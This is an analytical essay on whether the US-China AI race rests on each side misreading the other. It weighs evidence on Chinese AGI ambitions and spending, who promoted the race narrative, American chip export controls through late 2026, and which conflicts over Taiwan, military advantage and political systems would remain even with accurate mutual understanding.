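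On this account, better understanding could have removed much of the later arms race without ending the rivalry behind it. That estimate depends on reading motives from incomplete records, and Jervis warns that Soviet documents rarely make clear how afraid the leaders were. His view of the Cuban missile crisis shows how hard this is. Khrushchev apparently wanted missiles in Cuba partly to put pressure on West Berlin, which sounds greedy, but he probably had what sound like defensive reasons for wanting that pressure, namely to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany.

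### Should people distrust claims of a new arms race?

Belfield and Ruhl argue that in the cases of the German bomb and the missile gap, talented and well-informed people thought they were in a race, rushed to build weapons when they did not need to, and regretted it. Belfield and Ruhl therefore want governments to gather better intelligence and examine new claims of a race sceptically, including claims about AI. They add that AI may be especially prone to false alarms, because a country can fake progress in software more easily than it can fake a missile. Rivals may then spend heavily to match abilities that nobody has. Both writers still regard China and Russia as real threats, and they think the scientists of 1942 were right to act on what they knew.

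But two famous mistakes do not show how often such fears are wrong. People remember the missile gap because the error was so large, while a fear that proved correct tends to be remembered as foresight. Governments also miss real threats. The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, came almost four years earlier than American experts had expected, as Houghton recounts in a study of American scientific intelligence. Western governments also failed for years to see how large the Soviet biological programme was. A fair test would list every claim that a rival was ahead or catching up, including the forgotten ones, and count how many were right. Until someone does that, these cases support checking such claims carefully but not presuming they are false.

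American mistakes about German and Soviet weapons are weak evidence that arms races rest on misread aims. Americans were wrong about what each country had built or was about to build, but correcting those mistakes gave them no reason to think Hitler's or Khrushchev's aims were friendly. Better intelligence about a rival's laboratories could prevent similar mistakes in an AI race, even if it revealed nothing about what the rival wanted.

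How early a state corrects its misreading of a rival seems to matter a great deal. In 1942, accurate intelligence about Germany might have kept the Manhattan Project small. That intelligence came in late 1944, after most of the money had been spent, when the bomb had other uses and officials needed something to show Congress. The belief in a missile gap collapsed early in the American buildup, when there was still time to buy fewer missiles. Washington bought far fewer than the military chiefs wanted, but more than McNamara later thought necessary.

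When one reason for a programme fails, its supporters can usually find another, and AI has more reasons available than the atomic bomb had. Hatz reports that critics of the nuclear analogy point out that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy. If Washington learned that China was not racing, American companies, some of which cite China when they lobby, would still have customers to serve and data centres to pay for.

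## What does China want from AI, and how does Washington read it?

Politicians in both American parties say that the United States must beat China in an AI race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the transcript of a May 2025 hearing at which the Republican senator Ted Cruz told colleagues that America had to win the race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said much the same. President Joe Biden had insisted in his farewell address that January that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's statement, written in capitals, that whoever wins AI wins.

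Some of these people may mean only that the two countries compete for customers and influence, which few people dispute. Others mean that China is trying to build AGI before the United States does, and they use this claim to justify the United States rushing to build it first. If the claim is false, part of the American effort is based on a misreading of China.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

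The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission, which Congress created in 2000, listed this proposal first among its ten most important recommendations, and all 12 members voted to approve the report. They wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a rating that would put the project among the nation's top priorities.

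One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Garrison Lovely looked for the evidence on the day the report came out, and wrote in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that AGI came up only a handful of times in 793 pages, always where the commission recommended that the United States race to build it. He also found basic errors in the report, which called OpenAI a model and defined AGI both as AI that is at least as good as humans and as AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds.

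The commissioners may have known more than they published, since they received classified briefings and could put what they learned into a classified annex. But readers who haven't seen any such annex have to judge the claim on the public evidence.

That evidence mostly concerns China's general ambitions. In the report's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the commission found that China wanted to lead the world in science and technology, was making rapid progress in AI, and had many government-led and private efforts to build advanced models. A government could do all of this without trying to build AGI. The commission also found that the United States was ahead in models, advanced chips and total computing power.

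The commission's account of Chinese motives fits Glaser's insecure greedy state better than the rival in either the spiral or the deterrence model. According to the chapter, Chinese leaders see the world as increasingly hostile and want to stop depending on foreign technology, and fear of domination by more advanced powers has often driven their policy. They also hope to overtake the United States in every kind of national power and to prepare for a possible war over Taiwan. An American crash programme might discourage these ambitions, but it would probably make Chinese leaders more afraid.

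*Two Loops* (2026), a later commission paper, described a different kind of threat, one that does not depend on China racing to AGI. It described a Chinese strategy of releasing open models, which anyone can download, and using AI across the country's manufacturing, where it generates data that rivals lack. The paper warned that this strategy could give China an advantage even if the United States succeeded in limiting the computing power available for training.

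### General AI in Chinese government documents

American worries about an AI race with China go back to July 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, published the New Generation AI Development Plan. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes the plan's aim to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in international AI competition. The State Council wanted China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an AI industry worth about $150 billion.

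Lovely thinks the numbers suggest ordinary industrial growth. He compares the target with a 2030 market forecast of $155 billion for the Chinese AI industry and $224 billion for the American one. Planners who expected machines to outdo people at nearly every task by 2030 would surely have expected a much larger industry. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless traces China's stated intention to create AGI to the same plan. A plan this broad could support long-term research on general AI without making it urgent.

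Part of the disagreement is about translation. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI". In the spring of 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for developing it. This was the first time China's top leaders had used the term, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. An article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* later defined the term as systems that can do several tasks, as opposed to specialised ones. The industry ministry included it in a round of funding alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects were to build data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, when American companies were assembling clusters of about 100,000.

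More recent plans give general AI little space. AI Plus is a national programme for spreading AI through Chinese industry, mainly to boost growth and cope with demographic change. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the AI Plus plan contains no reference to AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, includes a promise to "explore development paths" for general AI, which Transformer takes as a sign that the government has not committed to a particular one. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

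Some official voices are less calm. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a leading scientist who once briefed President Xi Jinping on AI, wrote in *People's Daily* that AI was moving from "weak" to "strong" and had become a commanding height in the competition between great powers. By contrast, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has said that China will not engage in unrestrained international competition, but an American who distrusts Beijing can dismiss that as diplomacy.

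Plans are harder to dismiss than speeches, because ministries, provinces and companies use them to decide where to spend money. A Chinese AGI project could be secret, as the Manhattan Project was, but a large one would still need chips, electricity and researchers, and outsiders might notice.

### Money and chips

In April 2025 ChinaTalk staged a debate between a "Believer", who argued that China was racing to AGI, and a "Skeptic", who doubted it. Much of the argument was about spending. The table shows the main figures they used.

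| Spender | Per year | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of China | $28 billion | Planned support for AI and related industries over five years |
| Alibaba | $17.5 billion | Planned cloud and AI hardware over three years |
| Stargate (United States) | $100 billion | Intended spending on data centres for OpenAI |
| Amazon | $77.8 billion | Spending in 2024 |
| Microsoft | $75.6 billion | Spending in 2024 |
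| Google | $52.6 billion | Spending in 2024 |

The amounts are out of date and mix plans with actual spending, but the gap was very wide. The Bank of China's money was meant to cover robotics, new materials and biological manufacturing as well as chips and algorithms.

Low spending does not prove a lack of interest. The Believer argued that China would build enormous clusters if American export controls did not keep it short of chips. The Skeptic replied that China had added an estimated one million or more AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but had spread them across many small data centres, where they were often underused. The Skeptic's argument is stronger, because a government in a hurry can pool the chips it has, even if it cannot buy more. Transformer found in 2026 that Beijing had still made no concerted effort to pool its chips.

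A third round of China's state chip fund, worth $47 billion, is harder to interpret. A government racing to AGI would want its own chip industry, but so would one worried about the supply of chips for its factories and weapons.

### Companies that do want AGI

Several Chinese company leaders say they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek calls it his company's destination. Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu AI, says his company does research related to superintelligence and aims to lead the world. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI has called AGI the only meaningful thing to work on in the next ten years. Robin Li of Baidu is more doubtful and says nobody yet knows how to achieve it.

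Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, says AGI is his company's ultimate goal, and his reason is commercial. He argues that wages make up about half of the world's economic output, so a machine that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. An American executive could give investors the same reason, and it would still hold if China and the United States were close allies.

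We can learn less about the Chinese state from these ambitions because the state isn't paying for them. Liang met Xi and Premier Li Qiang in early 2025, after DeepSeek's models caused a sensation abroad. But hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats at the meeting with Xi, and the premier's annual report that spring focused on AI applications. The government has also been willing to slow companies down. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for regulators to finish their rules and license it for public use. According to Transformer, Zhipu raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing combined, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

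Chinese researchers also disagree with Silicon Valley, and with each other, about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to it. He and the computer scientist Andrew Yao think that a general AI must have a body and learn from the physical world. This slightly weakens the argument that low spending on chips shows a lack of interest in AGI, because a laboratory that followed Zhu's approach could be serious about AGI without wanting 100,000 chips.

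### What the CSET study found

CSET looked at research instead of spending. It searched papers that Chinese researchers published in Chinese and English between 2018 and 2022 for work that might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Most of the papers dealt with routine applications, but CSET also found a significant amount of research on technologies that could be steps towards AGI. This research was spread across many scientists and concentrated around Beijing. Foreign collaborators contributed to it but did not drive it. CSET concluded that China's claim to be working towards AGI was genuine and that other countries should take it seriously.

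The study is good evidence that many Chinese scientists are working on general AI. It is much weaker evidence of how badly the government wants the result, or how soon. Scientists can spend whole careers on a problem their government considers interesting but not urgent, and a count of papers does not show whether anyone is trying to build general AI before the Americans do. The study's papers also end in 2022, before the boom in language models that followed ChatGPT.

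ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had won its debate, especially on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon, and no central project to build it. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the American think tank Brookings, told Transformer that Chinese developers are racing towards other goals, such as efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, goes further in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. He concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States.

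None of this contradicts the CSET study. Chinese laboratories can be sincerely trying to build AGI while their government mostly wants better factories and hospitals. ChinaTalk also used a demanding definition of a race, which required leaders to think that AI able to surpass people at nearly everything was likely within years and worth enormous investment. A government that expects AGI to take longer might still want it very much.

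Steve Hsu, an American physicist who has long predicted that Chinese science would overtake the West, gave another explanation after meeting officials, investors and researchers in China. According to the blogger Gwern Branwen's summary of Hsu's account, in a comment that Lovely reprinted, the people Hsu met saw no need to race because they were confident that China could copy an American breakthrough within a few years and then sell it more cheaply. This second-hand report of private conversations is weak evidence, but if it is right, China may be holding back even though it does not intend to stay behind.

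### Military AI without a race to AGI

China is developing AI for war. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission lists several uses, none of which requires AGI: drones and other unmanned systems, data processing, help with military decisions, and "cognitive warfare" (influencing what an opponent thinks).

Someone who expects a war over Taiwan could therefore accept nearly everything the Skeptic argued and still want the United States to stay ahead in military AI. That person is mainly concerned with whether China would use force to take the island, and evidence about AGI budgets does not show whether it would. The evidence does weaken the case for a crash programme whose stated purpose is to reach AGI first.

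The same person might also worry about what China will want later. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that the Chinese Communist Party would eventually take AGI seriously. Evidence that it does not yet do so does not refute him, and could even encourage Americans to speed up while they have no rival. Branwen objects that a lead of a year or two is worth little unless the leader knows what to do with it. A visible American success would show Beijing that AGI is possible and might start the Chinese programme that Americans feared.

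### Who promoted the race story

Many Americans believe that the Chinese state is racing to AGI, though the evidence for this is thin. *When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, looks for an explanation by tracing how the American technology industry has used the idea of a race with China, and which policies it has promoted in the process. Liu's article for Transformer draws on the paper and takes its examples from newspaper advertisements, testimony to Congress, lobbying campaigns and company submissions to the government. The table lists some of these examples.

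| Who | What they argued | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg of Meta (2018) | Limits on uses such as facial recognition would leave America behind China | Lighter regulation |
| Scale AI | China was spending three times as much as America on AI | More military spending on AI |
| Anthropic | China could overtake America if it built powerful AI first | Tighter controls on chip exports |
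| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Freedom to sell chips abroad |
| Andreessen Horowitz (2024) | A California safety bill would let China take the lead | Defeat of the bill |
| OpenAI (2025) | American AI must prevail over Chinese AI | Faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules |

Some of these companies gained a great deal from the policies they promoted. Scale AI received a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, and Aschenbrenner started a fund, now reportedly worth more than $1.5 billion, that invests in chips, energy and data centres. The article also goes back to 2017, the year of the Chinese plan, when, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI Manhattan Project and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided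 that it was a sales pitch.

The belief also came from government. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that the United States was unprepared for Chinese competition in AI. Some of its staff, and researchers from CSET, later worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. After ChatGPT appeared, senior officials grew more worried that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage. Even a small chance of a Chinese AGI programme would alarm someone who believes this.

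The Trump administration still described AI as a race but changed what counted as winning. Several of its advisers doubted that AGI was close, and David Sacks, then the White House official in charge of AI, described victory as a world that runs on American technology. The Biden administration had used the race as a reason to restrict chip sales to China, while Sacks and Nvidia used it as a reason to allow more of them. People can agree about a threat and disagree about how to meet it, but since the race was used to justify both policies, it probably did little to decide between them.

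A claim can serve the person who makes it and still be true. Liu accepts that some advocates of the race are sincere, and Rendall and colleagues think that some believe their own story while others may be exaggerating on purpose. A motive does affect how much we learn from hearing the claim. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that China is racing to AGI. If American companies would warn of a race 90% of the time whether or not there was one, your estimate should stay at 20% after you hear their warnings. If they would warn 90% of the time when there was a race and 60% of the time when there wasn't, your estimate should rise to about 27%. The warning gives you no reason to lower your estimate in either case.

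The same caution applies to the study of who spread the race story. A search for people who gained from the story will find them, but it will not show how many officials reached the same view without any stake in it, or whether policy would have been different if the companies had kept quiet. Liu also discloses that Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is one of the organisations that helped shape the Biden administration's thinking, which makes the criticism a little more credible than if it were aimed at a competitor.

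### How the belief could come true

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues concluded that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They note that neither China nor the United States has imposed the kind of secrecy and technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons, and that China does not seem, at least in public, to be talking or acting as if it wants to get there first. Their sources on this point date from April 2025 to April 2026, so their judgement would not reflect a change of policy in Beijing over the summer or in September, when American politicians and companies were arguing about whether to slow down. One of those sources, an NBC News report from October 2025, already described people in China starting to talk about superintelligence.

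They fear that the United States could provoke China into racing by acting on a mistaken belief that it already is. In the assurance game described earlier, each country holds back only if it is at least 57% confident that the other will. Suppose Beijing puts the chance of American restraint at 65%, so it holds back. Washington wrongly believes that Beijing is racing and announces a crash programme. Beijing then lowers its estimate to 30% and starts racing too. American intelligence now correctly reports that China is racing, so the officials who predicted it appear to have been right all along.

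By then Washington would be right about what China was doing but wrong about why. The mistake would also be much harder to undo. Before the American programme began, an accurate report on Chinese plans might have prevented the race. Once both countries were racing, officials in each would need to believe that the other country would stop if theirs did.

American pressure already seems to affect Chinese policy. In March 2023 the State Council cited foreign "containment" as a reason to speed up China's drive for technological self-reliance. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect, in which American restrictions lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan,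 which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

But American talk of a race has not yet had the effect that Rendall and colleagues fear. The commission called for its Manhattan Project in November 2024, and the AI Action Plan followed eight months later. The Five-Year Plan that China published in March 2026 still promised only to explore paths to general AI. Either Beijing is hard to provoke, or it has not taken the American talk at face value. It has some reason for doubt, since Rendall and colleagues point out that the administration that declared the race has also let Nvidia sell China one of its more powerful chips.

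## What does the United States want from AI, and how does Beijing read it?

Understanding Washington better would calm Beijing only if the truth is less frightening than what Chinese leaders believe now. American leaders have said many times that they want to stay ahead of China in AI. A Chinese official who believes them is right about that goal, but may still be wrong about why they want the lead and how far they would go to keep it.

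### What American leaders say they want

The fullest statement of American aims is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), headed "Winning the Race". It opens by quoting President Trump, who calls it a national security imperative to achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan covers innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, notes that it treats AI dominance as a foundation of American security.

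In the White House's (2025) announcement of the plan, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable". He wanted America to remain the dominant force in AI for both prosperity and security. If security were the only motive, the United States might settle for less if it trusted China, but the economic motive would give it a reason to keep its lead even over a friendly rival.

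Trump returned to the theme in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slower pace. When a reporter in Ireland asked him on 13 September whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). His post the next day, quoted in RedState's *Trump* (2026), put the slogan in capitals and added, "We are leading China, and all others". Later that month he told the United Nations that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026). At the White House he said the race would have a winner and a loser and doubted that anyone could come second. *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа*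 (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper MK, notes that he gave no date or conditions for winning.

In his post, Trump was mostly arguing with other Americans, accusing critics of AI and data centres of a conspiracy that pleased only China. A president who wants to avoid regulating an industry has a reason to exaggerate the foreign threat, so Chinese analysts could fairly discount some of this as domestic politics. They would have less reason to discount the basic aim, because Trump had put it at the front of the Action Plan 14 months earlier, before the argument about slowing down.

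### What the chip controls suggest

Export controls are better evidence of intentions than slogans because they cost American companies money. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, eventually lost its entire share of the Chinese market because of the controls. The table shows the main changes to the controls, based largely on Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* and, for the H20 chip, on Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025).

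| Date | What Washington did | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Covered more chips, including ones designed to fall just below the limits | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Announced a worldwide licence requirement | None, because the Trump administration decided in May not to enforce it |
| April 2025 | Stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market | Tighter |
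| July 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again | Looser |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Allowed sales of the much stronger H200, case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres | Tighter |

American officials have given narrow and broad reasons for the export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first set in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), which described the chips as "used in military applications". BIS's rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, cited China's military modernization, weapons of mass destruction, human rights abuses and "military-civil fusion", a Chinese strategy for using civilian technology to strengthen the armed forces.

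Less than a week after announcing the rule, BIS gave a broader reason for it. Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022) reports that BIS told a public briefing the government now wanted to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. The phrase came from a speech by the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. Covington, another American law firm, called the new approach "technology containment" in *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022). The Chinese government describes it in much the same way, so Beijing's complaint is not just propaganda.

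The two governments can still draw different conclusions from the same controls, because the chips that train a shopping assistant can also help design a weapon. An American official who fears the Chinese army may see no safe way to sell them to Chinese retailers, while a Chinese official who knows the retailers have no military purpose may see no honest reason to cut them off. If Chinese leaders make the error Jervis describes and assume that nobody could honestly fear them, they will treat the controls as stronger evidence of hostility than they are.

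### Why would a country in a race sell chips to its rival?

The Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips from Nvidia and AMD to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data that a House committee released and Reuters reported. A government that put beating China to AGI above everything else would not allow such sales. Critics warned that Nvidia's H200 chip would help China's armed forces and reduce the American lead.

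Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions on the sales. China could receive no more than half as many chips as were sold for use in the United States. An American laboratory had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25% tariff as they passed through the country. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, said the sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Trump wanted America to have the best chips first without giving up foreign markets unnecessarily, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026).

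These reasons are more consistent with a country wanting to lead a market than with one racing for a decisive advantage. But selling chips can also keep a rival behind. Reporting on the December decision, Tom's Hardware says officials thought H200 sales could slow China's push to make its own chips, while Washington withheld the newer Blackwell and Rubin designs.

Beijing did not treat the sales as a friendly gesture. By May 2026, Washington had given ten Chinese companies permission to buy H200s, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says they held off after guidance from the Chinese government. Chinese officials reportedly worried that the chips could have hidden vulnerabilities, since they had to pass through the United States, and wanted companies to buy Chinese chips instead. If some American officials hoped to keep China dependent, this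 caution was not a misperception. The United States might have sold the H200 because it wanted good relations or because it wanted China to be dependent, so Beijing could infer little about American intentions from the sales.

Some chips did get through. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, but said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. By then, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. At the end of November, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026), Washington still allowed sales of the H20 and H200 but banned all of Nvidia's other AI processors.

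Meanwhile, Washington had closed a gap that let Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a Chinese company with large amounts of computing power. They also need one to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from getting around existing controls and to promote American technology abroad for legitimate commercial use.

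The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, so it could look like a calculated insult. But it grew out of a scandal at Nvidia that briefly put Huang out of a job and revived doubts about whether the company's best chips were reaching China. BIS disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the departments disagreed about whether to issue it. Chinese leaders who saw each tightening and loosening as part of one plan would be overestimating Washington's unity.

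### What Chinese officials, scholars and newspapers say

Chinese officials responded to the November rule with a legal and commercial complaint. *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, quotes the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as accusing the United States of overstretching the idea of national security and suppressing China's high-tech industries. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both ministries said the rule disrupted global supply chains and went against what the two sides had agreed, which the commerce ministry called a consensus between the two presidents. The ministry seems to have mentioned the presidents to appeal to Trump, and the warning about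 supply chains seems meant for the countries and companies caught between the United States and China.

Chinese officials had responded more mildly to Trump's talk of winning. On the day of his post in September, Guo warned against "fear-mongering" and "malicious competition" and called for AI that benefits everyone, according to Yeni Safak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*. This message appeals to countries that do not want to choose between the two powers, and Beijing gives up nothing by sending it.

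Some Chinese scholars use the same theory as their American counterparts. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao 2025), an essay from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, applies Herz's security dilemma to AI. Xiao argues that China's rise and its industrial plans made Americans fear for their global leadership, and that Washington responded with controls and an Action Plan about winning. From China, these steps look like attempts to contain its AI, preserve American hegemony and deny it a legitimate right to progress. Xiao wants both countries to stop describing the competition as a struggle for existence, agree on narrow areas that are off limits for security reasons, and cooperate on AI safety. The essay is in English and responds to another scholar's proposal for governing military AI, so its likely readers are foreign specialists who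 might take part in such talks. That gives Xiao a reason to stress mutual fear, because a conflict based on fear leaves more room for negotiation.

In October 2026, the state newspaper Global Times published a harsher account by the director of an institute for cyberspace governance at Fudan University. The author accuses Washington of approaching AI through "hegemonic preservation" and of suffering from "hegemonic anxiety", feeling safe only if nobody can challenge its lead. The author then describes a spiral in which American restrictions push China to develop its own technology, which Washington may read as a new threat and answer with more restrictions. The author also proposes that the two countries report AI incidents to each other and set up emergency channels. The article is meant to persuade foreign readers that China is ready to cooperate and that America is the obstacle. The author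 does not consider whether anything China has done might reasonably frighten Americans.

Other Chinese experts think American policy is less deliberate. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University attributes the November rule to domestic pressure and power struggles between departments. In *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), Shen Weizhong, a former foreign ministry official, says the Chinese regard such measures as "a natural part of the relationship" and have learned to keep their own promises step by step instead of all at once. This suggests that the Chinese government distrusts Washington but is not panicking.

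All of these people were speaking in public, mostly to foreigners, and the leadership's private beliefs may be milder or much darker. The speakers' central charge, that Washington wants to preserve its lead, matches what American officials have said. The Fudan author goes too far in suggesting that Washington treats Chinese progress as an existential threat that it must eliminate, since an administration with that aim would hardly have approved 900,000 chips. More accurate beliefs might therefore ease China's worst fears, but they would not remove its main complaint.

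### Who leads in AI

Some conflicts would remain even if each government understood the other completely. Asking whether each side would keep its current aims if it felt safe helps show how deep these conflicts are.

The United States and China both want to be first in AI, and only one of them can be. China set itself that goal in its 2017 plan. Trump wants to lead "China, and all others", which is the best evidence that the United States wants primacy for its own sake. A lead over Japan or Britain adds little to American security, but it does bring profit and prestige.

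There is also a good case that the wish for primacy comes from fear. Trump called dominance a security imperative, and a large lead is a sensible precaution against a rival whose aims may change. On this view, Americans would care much less about coming second if they were sure the winner would leave them alone.

Both motives seem real, but they probably produce different kinds of effort. Without fear, competing for first place in AI would be much like competing to sell the most cars, and neither government would have a strong reason to accept serious risks to win. The urgency comes mostly from insecurity. That insecurity might remain even if each country correctly understood the other's intentions, because if each feels safe only when it is ahead, they are in what Jervis calls a deep security dilemma.

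American leaders may also be wrong to think that speed protects their lead. The Conversation cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who points out that Chinese companies train their models partly on the output of American ones. He compares China to a water skier behind an American speedboat, who slows down when the boat does. If he is right, the United States could slow down and keep its lead, whatever China's intentions are.

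### Taiwan and its chips

In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the United States must "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan or risk setbacks in the relationship. China considers the island part of its territory, and Taiwan's elected government rejects that claim. This looks like a clash of final aims, because China's claim is much older than the AI race and Beijing would not drop it on learning that Americans were peaceful. The people of Taiwan also have their own wishes, so Washington and Beijing cannot settle the dispute just by understanding each other.

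Someone who thinks the conflict rests on insecurity could reply that China has lived with a separate Taiwan for decades. Chinese leaders may be able to keep waiting if they do not expect the island to become a permanent American outpost, and Washington would have less reason to arm Taiwan if it were sure China would wait. Reassurance could then postpone the conflict indefinitely without changing what anyone ultimately wants.

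Taiwan makes the most advanced AI chips, including those American companies use, and this adds a danger that comes almost entirely from insecurity. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 Cairo Review essay critical of export controls, warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not have. Fear of losing the AI race would then turn a dispute both sides can live with into a reason for war. Who should govern Taiwan is a real conflict of interest, but much of the pressure to settle it soon would disappear if neither side thought the other could win everything with the next generation of chips.

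### Military advantage

Governments rarely want military advantage for its own sake, so this conflict is the easiest to trace to fear. American officials cited China's military modernization to defend the first chip controls, and Chinese officers can cite the American lead in AI. If each country were sure the other would never attack or coerce it, both could spend less.

Part of the American fear may also be mistaken. The Cairo Review argues that the Chinese companies building the most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the armed forces, and that American officials have misunderstood military-civil fusion. It also argues that Chinese organisations with military ties are unlikely to put sensitive data in a rented data centre abroad. If this is right, the military case for the November rule is weaker, but Chinese commanders may still have a use for civilian models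 they can run at home.

The argument for a real conflict is that China wants to be able to take Taiwan and the United States wants to be able to stop it. A military advantage for one is therefore a disadvantage for the other, however well they understand each other. This makes the military competition partly a consequence of the Taiwan dispute. As long as that dispute lasts, if each side read the other's intentions correctly, it would give up only the arms it had bought against attacks the other was not planning.

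### Rival political systems

Many Americans would object to how the Chinese government uses AI even if that use threatened nobody abroad. The US government cited human rights abuses when it imposed the 2022 export controls, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in late 2024 that AI should benefit "democracies over autocracies". The Communist Party will not give up power to reassure foreigners. This conflict comes from opposed values rather than misread intentions, so more information would not resolve it.

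But countries with very different political systems have traded and lived in peace for long periods. The difference becomes a reason to race when each side expects the other to use AI to weaken or replace its system. The Cairo Review describes such a change in American thinking around 2021 and 2022, when a general worry about the misuse of advanced AI became a worry that China, an authoritarian state, might reach AGI first.

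Ideology also explains little of the Trump administration's policy. Trump's slogan would apply just as well to a democratic rival, and he held a joint meeting with Xi and Vladimir Putin at the Shenzhen summit. The countries' positions on global AI rules do not divide neatly into democratic and authoritarian ones either. In September 2026 Trump told the United Nations that he rejected global control of AI, while China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a framework based on consensus.

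The clash of systems is therefore real, but by itself it is probably a weak cause of racing. It becomes a strong cause for people who believe the winner could impose its system on the loser. An American who believes this would want to win even if the current Chinese government had no wish to export its system, because a later government might.

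## How much of the race between AI companies comes from misjudging rivals?

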